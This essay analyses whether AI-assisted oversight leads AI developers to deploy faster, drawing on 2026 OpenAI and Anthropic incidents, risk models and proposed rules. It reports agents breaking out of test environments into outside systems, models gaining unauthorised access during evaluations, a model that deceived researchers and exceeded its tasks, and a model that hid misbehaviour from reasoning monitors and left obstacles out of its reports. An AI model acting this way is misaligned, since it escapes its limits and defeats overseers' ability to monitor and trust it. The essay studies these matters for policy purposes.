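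The day after that post, OpenAI disclosed that other agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The improved monitoring could not have helped because it covered a different activity. OpenAI had focused it on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model could use tools.

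OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended monitoring to many more runs. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitors raise a top-priority alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under the new requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the pause was partial, since smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued.

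OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of chips, the company can therefore do about a sixth less work, because 100 units of work need 120 units of computing. More efficient monitoring would free some of that computing power. If a company used it for larger training runs, that would be risk compensation, but it would not show up in the company's release schedule.

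The same document comes close to proposing that AI-assisted oversight can support faster AI deployment. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards can "scale with model capability". OpenAI does not use this prediction to argue for going faster. But if safeguards only kept up with capability, the risk would stay the same, so the offset share would be 100%.

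In September a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's explanation for resuming on 1 October. OpenAI said that teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments, and that it had fixed the weaknesses they found. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that was both easy to exploit and invisible to its monitors.

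This episode ties AI-assisted oversight to pace most directly, because OpenAI resumed training partly because of what its AI testers found. If human testers would have needed two months for the same work, the agents saved about seven weeks, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that is realistic. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR, which studies what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

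Anthropic also paused some work and later resumed most of it. In late July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three evaluations run by outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It resumed most of this work after building an AI classifier that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and alerts a person. At the end of August, some environments were still on hold until staff could review them by hand or a better classifier was ready.

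Critics doubt that Anthropic knew enough about its own safeguards to judge them adequate. Representative Casar's office wrote to the company that the earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic conceded in September that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, but it is unclear whether they would catch the next unfamiliar kind.

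### Stronger safeguards, more capable models

Resuming slowed development adds speed, rather than just restoring it, when the work produces something the company would not have released under its old safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is the first candidate. In early August, OpenAI suspected that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that this might be the first such commitment by a leading company over cyber risks.

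OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and argued that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. On tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards turned off, Sol tried to attack off-limits targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra its most capable broadly deployed model.

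OpenAI's own rule barred it from releasing Astra without stronger safeguards, so all three conditions for compensation hold. The safeguards let the company go further than it otherwise could have, although later than it had wanted. It is unclear whether risk rose. The share of forbidden requests that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but if Astra's greater capability made each of those requests five times as harmful, that would cancel the gain. Nobody has published a figure for how much more harm each one did, and refusals are only one layer of protection. Still, Astra's cyber capability improved enough over Sol's to make increased risk a serious question.

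OpenAI had planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, describes a "breakneck" schedule that had produced several new models that month. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also relays a press report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. On either account, OpenAI held back a model it had an obvious commercial reason to release, so this is not a case of a developer restoring or increasing its pace.

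Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have appeared. It was the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which ask whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had made such monitors a central part of its safeguards in August.

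OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet and, after finding that the model was easier to trick, adjusted which requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz replies that similar test scores mean the company is losing ground, since a more capable model is harder to test and contain. His argument is persuasive on this point, because if the model behaved no better while its capabilities had grown, safety depended more on the external safeguards, and one of them had become weaker.

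GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably a case of added pace, though the cause is uncertain because OpenAI has not said whether it would have released the model without the additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also promises customers more work within the same usage limits, so the model may do more tasks as well as harder ones, which would raise the risk per year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

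In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

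The rewrite raised the company's permitted pace, but the reported reason was competition rather than better safeguards, which puts the change in the "neither" group. For safety this is worse than compensation, since a company that compensates has at least improved its safeguards. Defenders can argue that if a careful company paused alone, a careless one would take the lead. The race models give that argument some support, but they also imply that a credible promise to go slowly can persuade rivals to slow down too.

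In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everyone in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic met the goal with an automated method.

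A form of AI-assisted oversight arrived almost three months early, which provides a small natural test of risk compensation. Anthropic did not visibly speed up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that on 19 October the company announced a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research. On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. This is only weak evidence against risk compensation, because one improved filter test could hardly have decided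 the whole company's schedule.

Anthropic's position in August was less cautious. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Anthropic's condition matters because safeguards do not always work as planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure, in the same risk report, that one set of filters had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. A company that believed those filters were working would have overestimated its safety, like the developer in Trammell's model who thinks S is twice its true value.

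Amodei argues that careful choices by developers can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to make such choices. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory and considers it the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example. He says the company sometimes acts well against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The theory can also encourage risk compensation, because anyone who holds it can treat each improvement in care as a reason to keep competing.

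Compared with each company's earlier plans, the episodes sort as follows.

| Episode | Pace | What could change this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback, from 2022 | Possibly added | Records of why managers approved releases |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, July 2026 | Partly restored | Signs that tuning the monitor made it miss more |
| OpenAI's training holds, August | Restored | Proof that the restarted run was larger than planned |
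| GPT-6 Astra release, September | Added | Evidence that OpenAI would have waived its own rule |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause, September | Restored | An outside check that finds the fixes inadequate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Neither | Evidence of a commercial reason for shelving it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Probably added | Evidence that OpenAI would have released it anyway |
| Anthropic's new scaling policy, February | Neither | Evidence that better safeguards made the old promise seem unnecessary |
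| Anthropic's holds, July and August | Mostly restored | Missed incidents in the resumed work |
| Anthropic's delays, November | Neither | A faster schedule in 2027 than the company had planned |

### Learning or drift?

A company can also become less safe gradually, even when it has no improvement in safeguards to trade for speed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, that people can come to accept signs of danger without being reckless. Engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's rocket seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until those who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

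The authors compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They trace four mechanisms through the three cases and then look for them in AI companies:

- Commercial or political pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Warnings get stuck inside one part of an organisation and never reach the people who decide.
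- Overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee, as when Boeing employees did much of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The fourth is the most advanced in AI, according to the authors, because the companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Their method can show how such a drift works, but not how common it is. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and left out organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster, such as the aviation authorities who halved the distance between aircraft. They acknowledge that evidence consistent with their account does not prove it, that AI failures are harder to see than damaged seals, and that AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did. Departures of safety staff and revisions to safety policies fit their account, but also fit a company learning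 under difficult conditions.

They do suggest a way to tell learning from drift. If a company is learning, its policy changes should follow new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and its rules should become looser. By this test, Anthropic's February rewrite looks like drift and OpenAI's August restrictions look like learning. Anthropic's work on its training environments in April looks like both. Staff were creating environments faster than automated reviews could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. But Anthropic then froze all changes for about a month, before any public incident forced it to, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair.

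The test will be hard to apply to 2026 as a whole because safety incidents and rival launches came so close together that almost any policy change followed soon after both. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor and two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so the timing alone can't show whether OpenAI was responding to better safeguards or to its rival.

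### How much were the companies holding back?

Hedlund's conditions for compensation hold even more clearly for a company's own safeguards than for a regulator's, because the company built the safeguards and sets most of its own limits. Investors also give companies a reason to hurry. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The remaining question is how much restraint the companies had in the first place.

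OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone since July, when employees of the leading companies said in their petition that competition made this impossible for any company. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' claim was too strong, but competition may explain why most of the pauses were short.

The length of OpenAI's pauses gives a rough measure of its restraint. Between the start of July and the end of November, its two-week and 11-day pauses took up 25 of 153 days, or about a sixth. If the hold on its largest training run began with the disclosure of 21 July, that run stopped for 49 days in all, or about a third. If no training progress happened during the pauses and new safeguards made them unnecessary, training would go between a fifth and a half faster. A safeguard that cut the risk per step by more than a third would still reduce total risk, provided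 the faster pace did not itself make each step riskier. Progress continued during the pauses, so these figures probably overstate how much speed OpenAI could gain by giving them up.

On this evidence, developers showed enough restraint in training in 2026 that relaxing it could cancel out a modest safety gain, but not a large one. They were more restrained about who may use the models. OpenAI offers Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and Anthropic has an internal model that it doesn't plan to release at all. OpenAI intends to expand access through its Daybreak programme while it calibrates its safeguards to cause fewer interruptions. Compensation would be easiest to detect in decisions about access, by comparing how many people gain the restricted abilities with how much better the safeguards perform in independent tests.

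## When is more speed a good use of better oversight?

Aviation authorities arguably made a good trade-off when they gave up much of a safety gain to halve the distance between aircraft. Supporters of faster AI deployment can argue that better oversight allows a similar trade-off.

### What the wait was for

Suppose a regulator makes developers wait 60 days before releasing a model because its staff need that long to read the files and run the tests. AI tools then let the staff do the same work equally well in 20 days. If the wait existed only to give the staff time for this work, keeping the other 40 days would not make anyone safer.

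But during those 60 days, outside researchers may also have been looking for faults, and software companies may have been patching security holes that the model could exploit. Long FDA reviews similarly left time for side effects to come to light in Europe first, although nobody designed the delay for that purpose. Altman's reason for pacing AI is also that society needs time to harden. Faster reviews don't help with that unless AI also speeds up the hardening.

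### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a strong case against long delays. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and such a system might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now gives a longer average life than never launching when

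(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Below that threshold the gamble lengthens the average life, but that does not by itself make it acceptable. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, while most people who want better oversight want something in between, so Bostrom also considers how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk over time. The table applies his two life expectancies to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a fixed proportion each year.

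| Fall in risk for each year of waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | About 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | About 4 years | 3% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

If AI tools raised the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50%, the best delay would drop from nine years to four, and the launch would also be much safer. This is the best case for using better oversight to deploy sooner. Waiting nine years would cut the risk below 0.1%, but about one person in eight would die during the extra five years.

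The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate, so 2.5% of people die each year, whereas the actual 170,000 deaths a day are less than 1% of the world's population a year. Bostrom also counts only people alive today. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. Even on his present assumptions, he often favours moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

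### Ten steps at two speeds

Suppose ten steps of AI progress remain, developers take one a year, and each step carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Now suppose better oversight cuts the risk per step to 1%, and developers double their pace.

| | Risk per step | Risk per year | Total risk over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old oversight, one step a year | 2% | 2% | 18% |
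| Better oversight, one step a year | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Better oversight, two steps a year | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Better oversight, two steps a year, with haste adding risk | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

When the pace doubles and haste adds no risk, the offset share is 100% for risk per year and zero for total risk. If haste raises the risk per step to 1.6%, the offset share is about 220% for risk per year and about 60% for total risk. Two people who accept every number in the table could therefore disagree about whether better oversight had backfired, if one judges by risk per year and the other by total risk.

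Total risk is the better measure if the dangerous steps end. If developers continue at the same risk per step after the tenth step, they take twenty steps in ten years instead of ten, and the total risk over that decade is 18% again. Driving is open-ended in this way, but the dangerous steps in AI development might end if it eventually produces reliably safe systems.

Some dangers also grow with time rather than with progress. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes "state hazard", the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose that models already in use add a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until the ten steps are complete. Doubling the pace then removes five years of this danger.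 As long as the risks are small, more speed is safer when

years saved × ongoing risk per year > number of steps × risk that haste adds to each step

In the example, going faster is safer if haste adds less than half a percentage point of risk to each step. Haste raises the risk per step from 1% to 1.6%, so the slower pace is slightly safer, with a total risk of 18% compared with 19%. The benefit of speed also depends on the ongoing danger ending after the last step.

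### Paying developers in speed

The comparison so far assumes that the better oversight would exist at either pace. Supporters can reply that companies invest in oversight because it lets them release sooner. If so, the 10% risk at the old pace was never available, because nobody would have paid for the improvement. The realistic alternative would then be the old oversight with an 18% risk, and even the hasty version, at 15%, would be safer. OpenAI's work on Astra's safeguards fits this argument, since its own rules would have barred the release without them.

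Gan's model shows how a rule could create such an incentive. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes limiting each company's monthly risk of existential catastrophe, as assessed by outsiders, to a level such as 1%. A company at the limit would have to slow down and move computing power into safety research, so the more productive that research is, the sooner the company could advance.

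A limit like this works like Wilde's thermostat from month to month, but it can still lower total risk. A company that stayed at 1% a month for 30 months would run a total risk of about 26%. If better safety research let it finish the same development in 20 months, the total would be about 18%.

The incentive argument is weaker if developers would have improved their safeguards anyway, out of fear of lawsuits or of the technology itself. The extra speed then adds five points of risk in the hasty version without improving safeguards. A rule that blocks unsafe models, as Amodei proposes for frontier models, gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards without promising them a faster pace. Companies also respond to whatever the regulator measures, so an AI developer could invest in tests that make its models look safe, much as German banks underestimated their own risks.

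### *Existential Risk and Growth*

Trammell, whose notes on risk compensation show how safety work can backfire, has also argued that faster progress can make the world safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, study the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of this depends only on the current level of technology. Cumulative risk is therefore the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk times the years spent at that level. If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level, and cumulative risk halves.

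Speeding up can make sense even if the yearly risk is about to rise. In this model, the world has to cross the peak in risk at either speed, so a high peak is a reason to get past it sooner. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, suggests instead that speeding up stops making sense if the peak is high enough. That would be right if the world could stop before the peak, or if going faster made the peak higher.

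The result depends on several conditions, including that the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk first rises and then declines, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their main model, survival is possible only if doubling people's consumption more than halves the value of a little extra consumption.

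Even then, the gain from speed may be small. In their simulation, there is currently a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the jump would do more harm than good if it carried more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe.

Protective technology must also speed up along with dangerous technology. In one example from the paper, safeguards improve on a fixed calendar. Let *t* be the number of years from now. Technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, and the yearly risk is technology divided by (1 + t)². With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. With k = 1.5, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. Legislation and public hearings mostly follow the calendar, and so do harms that are slow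 to appear, as in the earlier example where faster releases put more faulty systems into use. AI-assisted oversight supports faster deployment only to the extent that it makes safeguards improve with the technology rather than with the calendar.

The result also changes if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it. In the model, yearly risk rises with the pace of development raised to a power, ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Unless society responds with more safety work, the pace doesn't affect cumulative risk when ζ is 1, as in the ten-step example without haste. When ζ is above 1, going faster is more dangerous. If the risk per step rises from 1% to 1.6% when the pace doubles, ζ is about 1.7. If all the danger came from development, stopping would be the safest path.

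A good policy response can make speed safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because a faster pace prompts more spending on safety. This result partly reflects an assumption that one safety effort can cover several experiments at once. The paper's example is testing wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. An AI monitor that watches many models is like the wastewater test, but expert judgement is more like the safety equipment because each new model takes up experts' time.

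Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Commentators have taken this further. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* ends by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) argues that slowing down usually raises the total risk, but it also quotes a passage in which the safest growth rate can be finite. If so, progress can be too fast as well as too slow, and nobody knows whether AI development is above or below the safest rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that they assumed policy was optimal, and that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

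### What a delay can buy

Waiting prolongs exposure to risk, but it can also help if people use the time to learn. Gan models an 18-month period in which a company's AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the modeled chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75%. In the alternative, the company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path.

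The supply of computing power quadruples each year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. The risk falls to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. How far the risk falls depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The 75% is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate from data. Still, in this example a delay can lower the risk of every later step, an effect that the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves out.

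### Who gains, and what nobody can undo

An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of going safely and could be delayed by a year. Bostrom puts a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying in a year at 0.05 to 0.08%, so the delay improves that person's odds of living to see a safe launch if it makes the launch even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to go safely. For someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to raise the chance of a safe launch to about 89%.

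Companies' interests also differ from the public's. A company collects the revenue from an early release, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used its products. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors should accept even more. The best pace for a developer, as in Trammell's one-developer model, is therefore a poor guide to the best pace for everyone else.

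A catastrophe also cannot be undone, whereas a government can end a delay at any time. Bostrom would answer that deaths during the delay cannot be undone either. He is right, but a delay would lead to the deaths of some people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them and prevent any future generations.

The risk of irreversible harm is also hard to learn from experience. If haste had raised the risk to 3% per step, developers would still have an 86% chance of completing the first five steps without a catastrophe. They could easily take that record as proof that haste was harmless, much as NASA took successful shuttle flights with damaged rocket seals as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

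### Where each side is right

When an updated coding assistant is about as capable as products already on sale, its faults will probably appear within weeks, and the company can withdraw it. If AI cuts the review from 60 days to 20 without missing more faults, and nothing else useful happened in the other 40 days, the regulator should let the company release the update earlier. Refusing would make users wait longer for it and teach companies that they gain nothing from better checks.

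The case for speed is much weaker for the first model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that greatly speeds up research on its successors. Withdrawing the model would not remove a weapon already made with its help, and tests designed for earlier models may miss the new danger. Speed could still be justified if the dangers already in the world are large enough. In the ten-step example, where doubling the pace saves five years, the ongoing risk per year would have to be more than twice the risk that haste adds to each step. Nobody has measured either number for AI, so anyone arguing this way should at least name the ongoing danger and explain why reaching the next model sooner would end it.

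## Which rules could keep part of the gain as safety?

Legislators could write rules that use part of a safety gain to speed up deployment and keep the rest as added safety, though each kind of rule has weak points.

### Caps and waiting periods

The simplest rule is a cap on the pace of deployment that stays the same as oversight improves. A legislature might allow each company one major new model a year and keep that limit when the regulator gets better tools. All of the improvement would then reduce risk, as in the race models once developers reach their ceiling.

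Developers can get around a cap by increasing whatever it doesn't count. If it counts models, they can make each model a larger advance. If it counts computing power, they can learn to get more capability from the same chips. Diario TI reports that Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds than limit computing power. That closes the loophole but requires a reliable way to measure capability.

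A cap also gives companies no commercial reason to improve oversight, and a cap that outlasts the danger delays useful products for no benefit. Legislators could set a date to review it. Better oversight will be the obvious argument for raising the cap at that review, so legislators should at least have to publish the expected risk per year at both the old pace and the new one.

A waiting period lets better oversight raise the permitted pace only after the new tools have worked on real cases for a set time, such as a year. The benefit lasts as long as oversight keeps improving. Suppose better tools halve the risk per step every year, and the permitted pace rises to match one year later. The pace doubles annually but stays a year behind the tools, so risk per year stays at half its original level. With a two-year wait, it stays at a quarter. Once the tools stop improving, the pace catches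 up and the safety gain disappears.

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. Anthropic's own version lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a wait would lengthen the development cycle. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days with AI help and would need 240 days without it. If it could use no AI during the wait, a 14-day wait would add 7 days to the cycle, or about 6%, and a 90-day wait would add 45 days, or about 38%. Both estimates are too high because the company could keep using its older models.

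Companies could also weaken the wait by interpreting it loosely. It covers only a "much more capable" model, so a series of smaller improvements might never trigger it. It also exempts safety work, and the history of training on human feedback suggests that making models reliable can also make them more useful.

### A target for risk

A regulator could copy the aviation authorities by setting a maximum chance of serious harm per year and having outsiders estimate the risk. This maximum would have to cover all of a company's models combined, as the AI Futures Project's proposed monthly limit does.

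TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds set how bad the harm must be, but a risk target also needs a probability, because a one-in-two chance of killing 51 people is far worse than a one-in-a-million chance. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

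Catastrophes are too rare to show whether a company is meeting a target. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per step, a regulator would have to see about 300 steps without a catastrophe, which would take 30 years at ten steps a year. The regulator would have to measure warning signs instead, such as how often overseers miss a dangerous behaviour, and hope that these signs rise and fall with the real danger.

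Good measures of these signs are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the main requirements of one proposal for governing frontier AI depend on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to build. A risk target adopted now would therefore rest largely on expert judgement.

Companies can also game the reports that such a judgement would rely on. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California disclosure law, alongside the scaling policy it wrote for itself. Outside measurement helps only if the measurer chooses the tests and the company doesn't learn them in advance.

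The regulator would also have to lower the risk target as oversight improved. If the target stayed fixed, developers could use the whole gain to deploy faster, returning risk to the same level, as in Wilde's thermostat analogy.

### Human time and slow steps

A regulator could require a minimum amount of human judgement for each decision. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff hours a year for judging applications and must spend at least 50 on each major one. It can decide at most 200 a year, however fast its AI tools gather the documents. If the government cuts the staff by 16%, as happened at the nuclear regulator, the agency can decide only 168. Companies then wait longer for decisions, which gives them a reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator.

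Reviewers could log the minimum hours without paying attention. At the software company where AI doubled output, reviewers coped by approving more changes without comment, and an official could similarly leave a file open all afternoon without reading it. To check for this, the agency could plant faults in some applications and publish how many its reviewers catch. The minimum would also do little if the law treated an application as approved whenever the agency missed a deadline. If the agency exempted minor updates, as it sensibly might, it should expect developers to describe major changes as minor.

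Some oversight steps depend less on staff hours than on waiting. Suppose that for each major model the tests take two weeks, expert judgement four, public comment eight, and the slowest kind of harm 26 weeks to appear, with all four steps running at once. If a developer cannot release its next major model until the slowest step has finished, it can release two a year, even if AI tools cut the tests to two days. Only detecting the delayed harm sooner would allow faster releases, which gives companies a reason to work on the part of oversight that needs it most.

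The list of necessary steps is the weak point, because anyone who wants more speed can argue that the slowest step is unnecessary, and they may be right. For example, the nuclear regulator's short environmental assessments dropped the public meeting and the comment period on a draft. If the list were in a statute, the agency could not remove a step just because it was slow.

Some harms also take years to appear, and waiting for them would stop nearly all releases. A milder rule would limit the number of users until the observation period ended. That would work for faults whose harm grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help a single user build a weapon.

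### Going back to a slower pace

Any of these rules might permit too much speed, so the law could also require an automatic return to the old pace. Without such a requirement, the FDA took sixteen years to begin relaxing its review deadlines. If the return is not automatic, an agency must argue for it against everyone who depends on the faster schedule.

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme of this kind for frontier AI developers. When a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities, developers pause certain activities, and they resume only if they reach set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions:

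- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

With a single auditor, a developer that fails does not fall behind the others, because they stop too. But each company then has to stop when a rival fails, so all of them have a reason to press the auditor for lenient tests.

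In this scheme a failed test triggers the pause, so a model could avoid it by hiding its abilities from the tests. A rule meant to protect a safety gain should also respond to failures of oversight. For example, the pace could drop when outsiders find a serious fault that the overseer had cleared, when reviewers miss too many planted faults, or when a company's monitoring turns out to have been switched off, as it was for Anthropic's contractors.

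Such a rule could discourage honesty, because staff who look for missed faults may slow down their own company. Legislators could reduce the problem by imposing a much longer slowdown for faults the company concealed than for faults it reported. Even then, a slowdown would not recall a model that anyone can download, or undo a flawed model's contribution to training its successor.

### A worked rule

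The following rule is only an illustration. Let h₀ be the measured risk per step before oversight improved and h₁ the risk afterwards. Let r be the share of the gain that the rule keeps as safety, between 0 and 1. Then

new permitted pace = old permitted pace × (h₀/h₁)^(1 − r)

If developers move at the permitted pace, risk per year is the risk per step multiplied by the pace, so

new risk per year = old risk per year × (h₁/h₀)^r

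Suppose better oversight cuts the risk per step to a quarter of its old value.

| r | Permitted pace, compared with before | Risk per year, compared with before | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2.8 times | 71% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 1.4 times | 35% | 14% |
| 1 | The same | 25% | 0% |

With r = 0.5, the pace doubles and risk per year halves, so the offset share is only a third.

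A positive r also protects against measurement error. Suppose the regulator measures a fourfold fall in risk per step, but the true fall is threefold. With r = 0, the pace quadruples and risk per year rises by a third. With r = 0.5, the pace only doubles, so risk per year still falls by a third. Risk per year would rise only if the true fall were less than twofold.

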